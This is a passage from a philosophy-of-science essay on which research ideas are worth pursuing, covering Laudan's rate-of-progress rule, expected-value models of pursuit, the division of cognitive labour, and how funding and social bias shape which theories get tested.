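Each person on the old programme now solves twice as many problems as each person on the young one. If these rates stayed the same, moving ten people from the young programme to the old one would raise the combined output from 10 problems a year to 11, but under Laudan's rule they should stay on the young programme.

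Someone choosing where to work needs to know what one more person would add, which neither the total rate of progress nor the average output per person measures. The ten people on the old programme may already be solving every problem that can be solved with present methods, in which case an eleventh would add nothing. Fischer observes that a line of research may make no progress only because everyone is busy with something they find more promising, and that this does not show that the neglected line lacks promise. If funders followed the rate of progress, they would give the neglected line nothing and then take its lack of results as confirmation that they were right.

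The rate also depends on the period we measure it over. Suppose the young programme is ten years old and solved 16 of its 20 problems in the last two years. Its rate is 8 a year over the last two years but 2 a year over all ten, which is no better than the old programme's. Laudan does not say which period to use. Fischer gives the example of particle physics, where researchers have looked for new fundamental particles since they found the Higgs boson in 2012 and have found nothing conclusive. The search looks stagnant if we measure from 2012, but particle physics looks like one of the most successful programmes ever if we measure over the twentieth century and the first years of this one.

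Particle physics also shows that it is unsafe to project a rate of progress into the future. Physicists who want a new collider costing billions have to explain the field's poor recent record. They can fairly reply that the record comes from searches at lower energies than the new machine would reach. But that gives no reason to expect new particles at the higher energies. Laudan's rule can't help a funder judge whether the trend will continue, because the rule assumes that it will.

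### Counting problems

All these calculations assume that we can count problems, which Koertge doubted. In the 1977 book, Laudan said that a state of affairs poses an empirical problem if someone thinks it is real and worth explaining. Koertge imagined a neighbour who believes that little green men are riding on his corn-picker and wonders why. By Laudan's definition he has a problem, and a theory that explained the green men would get credit for solving it. Koertge would have preferred to ask what is really puzzling given the knowledge of the time, and the problem would then be why the neighbour sees green men.

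She also asked whether any theory solves infinitely many problems, since infinitely many statements follow from it. Laudan had a good answer, which was that he counts only facts that someone has already observed, and there are finitely many of those. But the count can still be arbitrary. Koertge wondered whether an almanac solves scientific problems about when the moon will be full. If each full moon is a separate problem, an almanac that lists the dates solves hundreds of them, while an astronomer who explains why full moons recur about every 29 and a half days may have solved only one more. Laudan conceded that his theory still needed clear rules for telling problems apart and for weighing their importance, and called these promissory notes.

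The weights can easily change the result. If each problem in the old programme is as important as five in the young one, the old programme solves the equivalent of 10 a year and is the faster of the two. As Fischer notes, people who disagree about which programme to pursue will probably also disagree about which problems matter, so the rule is least useful in the cases where someone would want to use it.

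The difficulty most relevant to the problem of innovation is that a new theory has no rate of progress yet. Somebody has to work on it before it can solve anything, and the rule gives that person no reason to start. The rule still allows them to start, because Laudan said only that it is always rational to pursue the faster programme, and left open that there may be other good reasons to pursue a programme. But the first chemists to take up atomism needed one of those other reasons, and we do not yet know what it was.

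Twelve years after the book, Rachel and Larry Laudan offered a different explanation of how new theories get started. They dropped the assumption that all scientists in a field judge theories by the same standards. If they don't, a theory that most of the field rejects may already look better to a few people, who will develop it. The field can still agree later if one theory comes to dominate the others. Their example was recent developments in geophysics. This explains how a field comes to have innovators, but a scientist who shares the majority's standards and sees that the new theory fails them still has no reason to work on it.

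### Signs of promise before there are results

In 1976, a year before Laudan's book, the philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished two kinds of fertility in a theory. Proven fertility, or P-fertility, is the theory's actual success in opening up new areas and dealing with anomalies, which McMullin thought was evidence that the theory is true. Untested fertility, or U-fertility, is its potential for further development, such as extending it to new questions or unifying separate fields. Untested fertility is not evidence of truth. If anything, McMullin said, a theory with a lot of it is likely to be doubtful at present, because so much of the theory is untested suggestion.

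Laudan's rule measures only past performance, so it misses the untested fertility that McMullin identified. But McMullin did not say how to recognise untested fertility in advance, and Fischer thinks he separated it too sharply from proven fertility, since a theory's past performance is some guide to its future.

Whitt (1992), in *Indices of Theory Promise*, combined the two approaches. Some of her signs of promise are historical, drawn from a theory's record. One is whether its concepts have grown through use in research. Whitt (1988), in *Conceptual dimensions of theory appraisal*, described three ways this can happen: scientists can refine the concepts, borrow others from theories in different fields, or find that the theory accounts for several kinds of fact that had seemed unrelated. Another historical sign is whether the theory has become more accurate and solved more problems without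 assumptions invented for the purpose.

Her other signs, which she calls formal, are available from the beginning because they are features of the theory as it stands. They include anything in the theory that helps scientists decide what to do next, such as a good analogy. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, with light electrons moving around a small, heavy nucleus as planets move around the sun. Physicists understood the solar system well, had an established theory of it, and could see which part of the atom corresponded to which part of the solar system. They did not yet know how far the resemblance went, so the analogy gave them quantities to look for in the atom. An analogy stops being a sign of promise when scientists have checked everything it suggests.

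A theory may also come with an experimental strategy. Dalton could not calculate the weights of atoms from the proportions in which elements combine unless he knew how many atoms of each element a compound contains. Water contains about eight times as much oxygen as hydrogen by weight. An oxygen atom is therefore eight times as heavy as a hydrogen atom if water has one atom of each, but sixteen times as heavy if it has two atoms of hydrogen to one of oxygen. Dalton assumed that compounds are as simple as possible, so he took water to have one atom of each. He was wrong about water, but the assumption let chemists begin calculating and gave them definite values to correct. This may be why it made sense to work on the theory without accepting it, since a chemist who doubted that atoms existed could still see what to measure.

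Ease of testing is a reason to work on a theory, but it does not make the theory more likely to be true. The philosopher Will Fleisher calls such reasons "inquisitive reasons", because they concern whether an inquiry will go well. Hanson and Salmon wrongly assumed that they were weak reasons for believing the theory.

Fleisher also tries to rule out some considerations. He imagines a scientist, Sammy, who is more productive when she eats sandwiches and has to choose between two laboratories working on equally good theories. She would get more done at the one nearer a sandwich shop, but Fleisher denies that this is the right kind of reason, since it is too weak to include in the decision. Fischer replies that it would become the right kind if the effect were large enough. A laboratory with nowhere to eat might produce less science, but that would not make its theory less interesting. The sandwiches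 are a reason to prefer the laboratory, and we should keep this separate from the promise of the theory, although that is harder when the research depends on special equipment.

### Potential coherence and continental drift

In 2014, Dunja Šešelja and Christian Straßer tried to connect these signs of promise with a general theory of justification. They started from coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together. In Laurence BonJour's version, a set of beliefs is coherent to the extent that it is consistent, has many inferential connections among its parts, and explains a great deal. A theory must already be coherent to be acceptable, but to be worth pursuing it needs only potential coherence, that is, signs that it could become consistent, connected and explanatory with further work. They compare a theory at this stage to a painter's first sketch of a landscape,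 which cannot compete with finished paintings but may show that it could become more realistic than any of them.

Continental drift is their best case. Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass and had since moved apart. This one claim could explain why the coasts on either side of the Atlantic match and why the same fossils occur on continents separated by oceans. It also connected to physics and seismology, so researchers in those fields could contribute. But the theory had a large gap, because Wegener had no good account of what could move a continent. The comparison with a sketch is strained here, because the theory seemed to conflict with what geologists knew about the earth's crust, while a sketch is merely unfinished.

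For such cases Šešelja and Straßer also require a theory to have a "programmatic character", meaning that it comes with methods that let scientists keep working despite its problems and try to solve them systematically. Drift met this requirement too. In the early 1930s the Dutch geologist Felix Vening Meinesz concluded from the results of expeditions he had made with two American colleagues that heat must drive slow currents of rock inside the earth. Such currents might be able to carry continents. Drift was still not acceptable, but geologists could now investigate its missing mechanism.

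According to Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, continental drift was still barely a working hypothesis little more than half a century ago, and only a few scientists considered it worthy of attention. The usual account is that geologists accepted it in the 1960s, when new evidence arrived from the magnetism of old rocks. Pellegrini (2019) finds this too simple and thinks that the wider culture and the social groups involved also help to explain the change. If he is right, geologists came to accept drift less rationally than the usual account suggests, but this would not affect the case for working on it in the 1930s, which rests on what geologists knew then. That case also does not depend on Wegener having been right in detail. Fano and Macchia describe plate tectonics, the theory geologists now accept, as quite different from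 his original theory.

One weakness of potential coherence, which the drift example does not expose, is that two doubtful ideas can make each other look promising. Fischer's example is supersymmetry, a theory on which every known kind of particle has an undiscovered partner. Many physicists were attracted to it because it would satisfy a principle called naturalness, roughly the idea that a fundamental theory should not depend on very finely adjusted numbers. The currently accepted theory of particles seems to violate this principle. Supersymmetry would explain why the violation is only apparent, and naturalness in turn gives physicists a reason to expect supersymmetry. The two ideas fit together very well, but the principle has weak foundations, and experiments have repeatedly failed to confirm the theory. Critics suspect that each idea has made the other seem more credible than it should.

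Fischer also asks whether programmatic character belongs in a theory of justification, since nothing in BonJour's account corresponds to it. This objection seems less serious. If reasons for pursuit differ from reasons for belief, we should expect at least one reason for pursuit to have no counterpart in a theory about belief.

### What Copernicus and his critics disagreed about

Distinguishing acceptance from pursuit can also change how we understand past disputes. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding scientific disagreement*, argues that scientists who seem to disagree about which theory is better now are often disagreeing instead about which will be better later, or about which questions matter most.

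His first example is sixteenth-century astronomy. Followers of Ptolemy put the earth at the centre of the universe, and followers of Copernicus put the sun there. Kuhn had explained their disagreement by saying that they applied shared values, such as simplicity, differently. Ptolemy had added small circles, called epicycles, to the planets' main orbits to explain why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Copernicus could explain this in outline without epicycles, but he needed them to predict positions as accurately as the best earth-centred models did. An astronomer could therefore think either system was simpler.

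Lichtenstein objects that this cannot explain why Copernicus himself left the old system. When he started, no worked-out sun-centred system existed for him to prefer. He thought astronomers had spoiled an elegant theory by adding devices to make it accurate, and he especially disliked the equant, a point away from the centre of a planet's orbit from which the planet's motion would look uniform. This dissatisfaction was not enough, since he had nothing better. He also had to make two judgments about what future work would achieve, namely that further revision was unlikely to make the old system both simpler and more accurate, and that he might do better by starting from a different idea.

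Lichtenstein finds that astronomers agreed more than one would expect about the merits of Copernicus's system, published in 1543. Many admired the way he had got rid of equants. Tycho Brahe and a group of astronomers at Wittenberg admired it so much that they tried to use his methods in systems that kept the earth at the centre. Nearly everyone also agreed that a moving earth conflicted with Aristotle's physics, in which heavy things fall because their natural place is the centre of the universe. Some took this as a reason to keep the earth still. Others, including Galileo, treated it as a research problem and looked for a new physics. Lichtenstein concludes that a theory's weaknesses can attract scientists to it, provided it is promising in other ways.

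Lichtenstein accepts that astronomers' beliefs about whether the earth moves affected which system they worked on. Someone who was certain that the earth stood still would not have expected much from Copernicus. But Lichtenstein denies that these beliefs alone determined the choice. The evidence from Wittenberg supports him, because astronomers there used the parts of Copernicus's work that they found promising and set aside his claim that the earth moves. Acceptance and pursuit are therefore different, though they influence each other.

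Laudan also thought that the early Copernicans were right to work on the theory but would have been wrong to accept it. The historian Robert Westman had suggested that Rheticus, a young mathematician who became Copernicus's first disciple, was drawn to the theory partly because he wanted a father figure. Laudan replied that this may be true but could not make it reasonable for Rheticus to accept the theory, and that in the sixteenth century it was more rational to accept an earth-centred system. This seems correct, though it may sound harsh to readers who know that Copernicus's theory later prevailed. It is no criticism of Copernicus, who had the good reasons he needed to develop his theory.

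### Promising theories and finished ones

A theory can be worth pursuing even when there isn't good reason to accept it, as drift was in the 1930s. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. Most existing research supported the view that excess acid causes them, so other doctors had no good reason to accept the new theory at first. But they had excellent reasons to investigate it, because it suggested straightforward tests, such as growing the bacteria from patients' stomachs and seeing whether antibiotics cured the ulcers. Marshall and Warren turned out to be right and received a Nobel Prize in 2005, but running the tests in 1983 would have been just as worthwhile if the results had gone against them.

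A theory can also be acceptable without being worth pursuing. The philosopher Thomas Nickles compares two achievements that each solved an old problem. In the late nineteenth century, David Hilbert settled the main question about invariants, which are algebraic expressions that stay the same under certain changes of variable. The work was so successful that it ended the research programme, which by Laudan's measure had a high total of solved problems but a rate of progress close to zero. When James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, the two matching strands immediately suggested how living things copy their genes, and a new field grew out of it. Both results were fully acceptable, but a young researcher would have been much better off working on the second.

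DNA also shows that pursuit can continue after acceptance, although Laudan's wording suggests that it comes before. Biologists went on working with the double helix for decades after they accepted it.

Whether a theory is worth pursuing can also depend on who would do the work and what their goals are. Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, in *The rationality of scientific reasoning in the context of pursuit*, say that it is rational for someone to pursue something if and only if doing so serves a given set of goals. A philosopher who lacks the training for climate research can believe it is extremely valuable and still have no reason to take it up. Similarly, two astronomers could have agreed entirely about the promise of Copernicus's theory, but if one was good at calculation and the other at mechanics, they might have had reason to work on different parts of it, or only one might have had reason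 to work on it at all.

These accounts explain why it can be rational to work on a theory one does not accept, but they help much less in choosing among several promising theories. Whitt does not say how to weigh a good analogy against a powerful new instrument, and Šešelja and Straßer do not say how much potential coherence is enough. Jamie Shaw doubts that anyone can find even minimal criteria for research with no practical deadline. Others think the choice requires estimating what the work would cost and what it might yield. A doctor in 1983 could have made a rough estimate for the bacterial theory of ulcers, since a trial of antibiotics cost little and millions of people had the disease.

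## How are the benefits and costs of pursuing an idea weighed?

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought that choosing a hypothesis to test was a matter of economy. He wrote that hypotheses "inundate us in an overwhelming flood", but testing even one of them takes time, energy and money that might have led us to other ideas. Peirce concluded that economy would override every other consideration, and that there were in fact no others. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, quote this passage and agree that economy matters a great deal, but see no need to accept that it is the only consideration.

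Peirce, who also worked as a government-funded geoscientist, set out his theory in a note of 1879. Wible (1994), in *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research*, describes it as an economic model for selecting research projects, and thinks it may have been the first piece of modern scientific research in economics. Fischer mentions a recent argument by Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer that the theory was really about which data to collect. The passage about the flood is clearly about hypotheses, but some of Peirce's examples are about measurement.

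In *§23. Economy of Research*, Peirce imagines someone dividing a fixed fund of energy, time and money among several investigations. More precise knowledge is more valuable, but each further gain in precision adds less value. In *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude*, he gives the comic example of a surveyor called Phoenix, a humorist's pen name, who wanted to know the length of a route out of San Francisco. Phoenix measured one part with extreme precision, at great expense, and took a driver's guess for the other. If the guess may be wrong by half a mile, knowing the measured part to the nearest inch is useless, and Phoenix should have spent his next dollar on the driver's part. By the same reasoning, a funder should ask where more money would add most to our knowledge.

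AI has recently made hypotheses easier to produce, but has often done less to make them easier to test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists about their use of AI. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, points out that the researchers found these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. A longer list of hypotheses also may not contain more good ones. In an interview with Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu said that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, although he suspected that many were worth considering. He said that scientists now face a choice between a hypothesis that is easy to test but would add little and one that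 is uncertain and expensive but might be worth much more.

### The expected value of working on an idea

Rune Nyrup proposed a way to compare such hypotheses in 2015, and Curtis-Trudel and colleagues have developed it further. Someone who pursues a hypothesis may end up accepting it, rejecting it or remaining agnostic, which means that she still cannot tell. Each outcome has some value for knowledge. We multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add the results, and subtract what we expect the work to cost:

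Net value = V(accept) × P(accept) + V(reject) × P(reject) + V(agnostic) × P(agnostic) − expected cost.

The probabilities are all conditional on someone doing the work. They measure how likely the researcher is to reach a given conclusion, which may differ from how likely the hypothesis is to be true.

Here are two ideas, with invented numbers:

| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | worth 20, probability 60% | worth 200, probability 8% |
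| Rejection | worth 5, probability 30% | worth 10, probability 72% |
| Agnosticism | worth 0, probability 10% | worth 0, probability 20% |
| Expected value | 12 + 1.5 + 0 = 13.5 | 16 + 7.2 + 0 = 23.2 |
| Expected cost | 8 | 12 |
| Net value | 5.5 | 11.2 |

Idea B is much less likely to succeed, but it is about twice as good an idea to pursue, because whoever works on it will probably reject it and learn something by doing so. If we counted only the successes, both ideas would have a net value of 4.

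Particle physicists used a similar argument for the Large Hadron Collider. From the 1980s until 2012, they expected to learn a great deal whether the collider found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) discusses such arguments as "no-lose theorems". Few ideas would teach us so much either way. Physicists would have had to rethink an important theory if there had been no Higgs boson, but ruling out one of thousands of possible explanations tells us very little.

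Working on an idea can make sense even when everyone knows it is false. Physicists study the Ising model, a drastically simplified picture of a magnet, and social scientists study Thomas Schelling's equally simplified model of how neighbourhoods become segregated, though nobody expects to accept either as accurate. Working on a false model can improve a technique or contribute to a better model. The formula has no separate term for these by-products, so we have to include them in the value of each outcome.

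The cost can also depend on the outcome. Some ideas are easy to confirm if true but hard to refute if false, and others are the reverse. For example, B's expected cost of 12 could come from a cost of 60 if the scientist accepts B, 5 if she rejects it and 18 if she remains agnostic. She would then have to spend a lot only in the unlikely case that B keeps passing its tests. This is a good reason to do the cheap tests first, and it makes bold ideas less risky to pursue than their total cost suggests.

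Curtis-Trudel and colleagues emphasise that the cost also depends on which methods are available. If a new method reduced the cost of pursuing A from 8 to 2, A's net value would rise to 11.5 and exceed B's, although nobody would have learned anything new about either idea. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the structures of proteins. Biologists can use a prediction as a starting hypothesis, which often lets them determine the real structure by experiment much faster. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness", in which scientists may overrate an idea because they have a fast and easy method for pursuing it.

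### How much the estimates can bear

Fischer doubts that anyone can calculate such values exactly. We would have to measure knowledge in the same units as cost, know all the possible outcomes in advance and give each a precise probability. None of this is realistic for basic research. But the framework still helps with easy comparisons. We should choose the more promising of two projects that cost the same, and the cheaper of two that are equally promising.

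Comparing A and B is harder because B has a larger potential benefit but also costs more. Suppose the chance of remaining agnostic about B stays at 20%, so any reduction in the chance of acceptance raises the chance of rejection by the same amount. If p is the probability of acceptance, B's net value is 190p − 4. This is 11.2 when p is 8%, 5.5 (the same as A) when p is 5%, and slightly below zero when p is 2%. A funder who cannot tell whether p is 8% or 2% does not know whether B is twice as good as A or not worth its cost.

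The calculation also treats every acceptance as equally good, although scientists sometimes accept false ideas. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues mention that separating these cases, as Nyrup does, could make the model more exact. Suppose that accepting B is worth 240 if it is true but does harm worth 80 if it is false. If scientists who accept B would be right seven times out of eight, acceptance is worth 200 on average, as before. If they would be right only half the time, it is worth 80, and B's net value falls to 1.6, well below A's. Mistaken acceptance is a particular danger with unlikely ideas, because when only a few of the ideas that scientists test are true, even a fairly reliable test can pass more false ideas than true ones.

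This suggests that we should trust a high expected value less when it depends on a small probability that nobody can check, and more when the work would be informative whatever the result. It does not give us a reason to go back to choosing the most probable idea.

### Weighing by judgement

Duerr and Fischer still compare benefits and costs, but they don't calculate them. They suggest judging an idea's benefits by the theoretical virtues it has or could plausibly acquire. Their list, mostly from Kuhn, includes accuracy, consistency, simplicity, fertility, and the ability to explain things and to connect facts that seemed unrelated. Their approach resembles Šešelja and Straßer's potential coherence, but it covers more virtues and can also explain why deliberately false models are worth studying.

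Duerr and Fischer identify the costs of pursuing an idea with the mental effort an ideal scientist would need. An idea takes less effort if its mathematics is simple, if it resembles something scientists already understand, or if it fits established fields well enough that scientists can borrow results from them. Cosmologists, for instance, work with their standard model largely because it is convenient, fitting a wide range of data with only six or seven adjustable numbers. The costs also include whatever scientists could have achieved by working on something else.

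Curtis-Trudel and colleagues call Duerr and Fischer's omission of money, time and equipment an oversight. Duerr and Fischer do say that a more realistic assessment would include such things. Their simplification is reasonable for comparing two theories on paper, but it would be useless for deciding whether to build a collider. A smaller problem is that some virtues count as both a benefit and a lower cost. Simplicity is desirable in a theory and also makes the theory easier to work on, so an evaluator has to credit these as separate advantages without counting either one twice.

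Scientists also disagree about how much each virtue should count. Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made accurate predictions, but Einstein thought that it conflicted with the rest of physics and was not very coherent, and Bohr disputed both complaints. To keep the weights from being arbitrary, Duerr and Fischer want evaluators to test their weights against theories they already regard as outstanding, such as relativity, and against their general views about science. If an evaluator gives familiarity so much weight that she would have ranked relativity below its rivals, she should change the weight or reconsider her admiration for relativity. She keeps adjusting her weights, examples and general views until they agree, a procedure that philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

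Duerr and Fischer add that evaluators should be knowledgeable and impartial, and that we should trust real evaluators to the extent that they approach this ideal. They expect most evaluators to admire the same past theories and so arrive at similar weights. Even if so, this is less reassuring than they suggest, because people who admire the same theories may share blind spots, and are perhaps most likely to undervalue an idea unlike those theories.

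Careful evaluators may still disagree, and Duerr and Fischer think this is appropriate, since different scientists can pursue different ideas at the same time. That doesn't much help a funder who can afford only one. Their approach avoids having to express knowledge and effort in the same units, but evaluators still have to judge how likely an idea is to acquire the virtues it promises, which is as hard in words as in numbers. Rough numbers at least let two people who disagree find out why. For example, one may think that B has a smaller chance of success, while the other thinks that its success would be worth more.

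### Reasons that are too weak to count

Whether we use numbers or judgement, we have to decide which considerations to include. Fleisher would not count the sandwich shop among Sammy's inquisitive reasons, because its effect on her research is too weak.

His argument, as Fischer presents it, is a dilemma. Many other reasons are as weak as the sandwiches, such as a shorter commute or a quieter office. If Sammy considered them all, the decision would become too complicated to make. If she considered the sandwiches but not the others, she would give the sandwiches too much weight. So she will decide better if she ignores all such reasons.

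This argument shows only that weak reasons are not worth including. With numbers, Sammy could check whether the sandwiches matter. If they reduced the cost of pursuing A from 8 to 7.9, they would make no difference to the choice between A and B. Someone who relies on judgement can't check this way and may give too much weight to a small advantage that is easy to picture, so she needs Fleisher's rule more. Larger practical advantages can still count, and Šešelja and colleagues include them whenever they serve the goals of knowledge.

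Some strong reasons also have to be left out because they do not promote inquiry. Fischer mentions Remco Heesen's observation that scientists have an incentive to publish more results rather than spend more time making sure others can reproduce them. Publishing quickly may be excellent for a scientist's career, but that does not make it a good way to advance knowledge.

### Knowledge and other goals

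The values of ideas A and B represented only gains in knowledge, but most funders have other goals too. Šešelja and colleagues call a pursuit epistemically worthwhile if it serves only goals of knowledge, and practically worthwhile if it serves a combination of these and other goals. Suppose anyone who established idea A could also use it to develop a medical treatment, which a health charity values at 15 on the same scale. Since A has a 60% chance of acceptance, this raises its net value by 9, to 14.5. The charity should then prefer A, while a funder interested only in knowledge should still prefer B, even though they agree on every probability and cost.

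Practical goals can also count against research that is good for knowledge. Šešelja and colleagues point out that developing nuclear weapons provided more evidence for theories in nuclear physics. One can think this work was wrong and still think the theories were worth pursuing by other means.

Marina DiMarco and Kareem Khalifa treat some such objections as prohibitions rather than costs. They would prohibit experiments that make laboratory animals suffer unnecessarily, though they allow that something more important can override a prohibition. Fischer replies that we would then need further rules about when to override one, and that most projects have both attractions and drawbacks, so we have to weigh them anyway. He is right about ordinary drawbacks, but a funder could still sensibly exclude a few kinds of research from the start and weigh only the rest, because otherwise a large enough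 promised benefit could justify any kind of research.

Epistemic and practical goals are not always easy to tell apart. Biologists may think a basic question is important because its answer would help the whole field of cancer research. That seems like an epistemic goal, but the field is important mainly because people want to cure cancer.

Practical goals often have deadlines. A vaccine, for example, is worth much less after the epidemic. Jamie Shaw thinks basic research has no such deadlines, because only the scientists' careers depend on getting the result sooner. Fischer disagrees, arguing that if physicists build no successor to the Large Hadron Collider, young particle physicists will have no comparable experiments to train on, and the field may lose people who could have continued the work later. Postponing a project can therefore do harm beyond the delay itself, and we should count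 this among the expected losses from funding something else first.

### What one scientist should do and what a field should do

Šešelja and colleagues say that an idea's serving a certain goal gives people a reason to pursue it only if they share that goal. The goal may belong to one scientist, a research centre or a whole field, and these may have good reasons to make different choices.

A research centre, for example, has to choose a set of projects that fits its budget. Suppose it has a budget of 12 and is considering a third idea, C, which has an expected value of 10 and costs 4. Idea B is the best single project, with a net value of 11.2, but it would use the whole budget. A and C together also cost 12 and have a net value of 11.5, so the centre should choose them. A scientist with the same budget but time for only one project should choose B.

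A field also has to avoid putting everyone on the same project. The philosopher Philip Kitcher studied this problem in 1990 as the division of cognitive labour. In a simple version, four scientists are trying to solve a problem that only one of two approaches can solve. They all agree that the right approach is A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. Each scientist working on the right approach has an independent 50% chance of success, so if n of them work on it, at least one will succeed with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ. These numbers are invented too.

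| Scientists on A | Scientists on B | Chance that someone solves the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 66% |
| 3 | 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 61% |
| 0 | 4 | 28% |

If each scientist works on the approach that is more likely to be right, all four will choose A, and the group will have a 66% chance of success. The group would do better to move one of them to B. The fourth person on A adds only about 4 percentage points, because if A is right, the other three will probably solve the problem without help. The same person would add 15 points by working alone on B. The group should keep one person on B unless A is more than about 89% likely to be right.

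Duerr and Fischer point out that general relativity was worth working on despite its slow progress from about 1925 to 1955. Most physicists were busy with other things, and the field later revived.

An individual scientist has a less obvious reason to volunteer for B, which will probably fail. Kitcher answered that less noble motives can help, since someone who wants credit for a discovery has a reason to choose the less crowded approach. With these numbers, that reason is slightly too weak. If everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to get the credit, each of the four scientists on A has about a 16% chance, while anyone who moved to B would have a 15% chance. If a fifth scientist joined A, each one's chance would fall below 14%, and one of them would do better by moving to B. But the best division of five scientists has two on B, so competition for credit would still leave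 too few there. A funder could correct this by paying someone to work on B.

The best division depends heavily on what a person can achieve alone. If nobody could make progress without at least one colleague, a single scientist working on B would achieve nothing, and the group should divide equally. The model also assumes that one of the approaches is right. If both could be wrong, spreading people out gives less protection, especially when the approaches have a common origin and might therefore contain the same mistake.

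A field may even have reason to support a theory it does not expect to need. Šešelja and Straßer want science to maintain alternatives to its accepted theories, so that scientists have something to turn to if one fails. Virmajoki (2023), in *Pursuitworthiness in the scheme of futures*, replies that this would waste resources if no such crisis came. He concludes that a research programme is worth pursuing only relative to some goal or possible future, but adds that it can be reasonable to prepare for a future we think unlikely. As with insurance, how much a field should spend on this preparation depends on how likely the crisis is, how much harm it would do and what the alternative would cost to maintain. A scientist might reasonably decline to devote her career to a theory her field will probably never use, even if the field has good reason to pay someone else to work on it.

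## Can the choice of what to pursue change what later counts as justified?

Scientists usually judge a theory by comparing it with its rivals, but only those that someone has developed far enough to test. Which rivals those are depends on earlier decisions about what to pursue. So even if scientists test faultlessly, they can only pick the best of the available theories. If nobody had worked on the idea that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, doctors could have carefully compared the remaining theories, accepted the best one, and still been wrong.

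Evidence cannot favour a hypothesis that nobody has proposed. This complicates the conventional view, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science*, that social values may freely influence which hypotheses scientists propose because only evidence decides which survive.

### The best of a biased set

Okruhlik (1994), in *Gender and the Biological Sciences*, makes this argument about theories of sex differences. She imagines a series of theories about female behaviour, all proposed by men in a deeply sexist culture. At each stage, scientists choose among the available theories by purely objective standards. Even if the theories differ greatly, the winner will contain a sexist assumption if they all share it. It will be "the best of the sexist rivals" and will look better confirmed with every test it passes.

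One of her cases, taken from the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling, is the nineteenth-century attempt to explain women's supposedly lower intelligence by their brains. Scientists began with brain size, but by that measure elephants would be more intelligent than people. They tried the ratio of brain to body, found that it favoured women, and quickly dropped it. Comparing the bones of the face with those of the skull gave the wrong answer for birds. They then settled on the frontal lobes, which they thought were larger in men. When newer research pointed instead to the parietal lobes, which they had thought were larger in women, they looked at the data again and decided that women's parietal lobes were smaller.

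These scientists rejected one measure because they disliked the result. But even their fair tests, such as the one with the elephants, eliminated only one version of the theory at a time. Every replacement assumed that women were less intelligent for biological reasons, so comparing the versions could not count against that assumption.

Shared assumptions also affect what scientists treat as evidence. Anthropologists who believed that male hunting drove human evolution concentrated on stone tools, which they assumed hunters had used. Others later suggested that women gathered up to 80% of the food in hunter-gatherer societies, and that the earliest tools may have been sticks and reeds for digging and carrying. Assumptions can also affect how experiments are designed. The researcher Carpenter tested the idea that dominant males keep order among rhesus monkeys by removing those males from a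 group. He never removed other monkeys, so he could not tell whether removing any monkey would have had the same effect.

Okruhlik's main philosophical opponent is Laudan. The sociologist David Bloor had argued that infinitely many theories could fit any set of data, so social factors must help to decide which one scientists accept. Laudan replied that scientists never face infinitely many theories. They are lucky to have two serious ones, and can eventually find good reasons to prefer one. Okruhlik points out that this doesn't answer Bloor, because it doesn't explain why scientists had those two theories and not others. She keeps the distinction between discovery and justification, but argues that if justification is a comparison of existing rivals, then the origin of those rivals is relevant to it.

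This argument does not commit the genetic fallacy. A theory's sexist origin does not show that it is false, or even worse than its rivals. But if all the rivals share that origin, we have reason to doubt that the comparison included every serious possibility. Okruhlik therefore recommends a more varied scientific community. She claims it was no accident that certain hypotheses appeared when more women entered science, but she does not claim that women reason differently from men.

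Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan reached a related conclusion about pollution research in *How Values in Scientific Discovery and Pursuit Alter Theory Appraisal* (2009). They argue that values unrelated to truth can affect how theories are later appraised by influencing which questions scientists ask, how they design experiments, and which hypotheses they create and pursue. Suppose toxicologists are mainly worried about accidental poisoning and test a chemical only at high doses. They may report every result honestly, but nobody will have the data to judge a hypothesis about low doses, even if most people encounter the chemical that way.

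### How a sponsor can bias a field without corrupting anyone

A rival can also lose because nobody pays for the work it needs. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with drugs for arrhythmia (irregular heartbeat). Many doctors believed that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks, as the Harvard professor Bernard Lown had proposed. But Lown warned in 1979 that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group judged the drugs by whether patients died. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, who were more enthusiastic about the drugs, judged them by whether they suppressed arrhythmias, a test that took days or weeks instead of years and cost far less.

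Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker method. When Winkle later noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his funding, published a great deal and became influential, but his views were the same as before he worked with industry. The quicker method gradually became standard, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989, a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

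Holman and Bruner built a computer model to check whether a sponsor could have this effect if every researcher were honest. In the model, twenty researchers choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time on average, and giving no drug, which succeeds 50% of the time. The researchers use different methods, which affect what they count as a success, so each has her own success rate for each treatment, drawn at random from a normal distribution around the average. A wider distribution represents more diverse methods.

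In each round, a researcher runs between 50 and 100 trials of the treatment she thinks is better. She then updates her beliefs by Bayes's theorem, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in contact with. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the methods of someone still there. Newcomers are more likely to copy more productive researchers.

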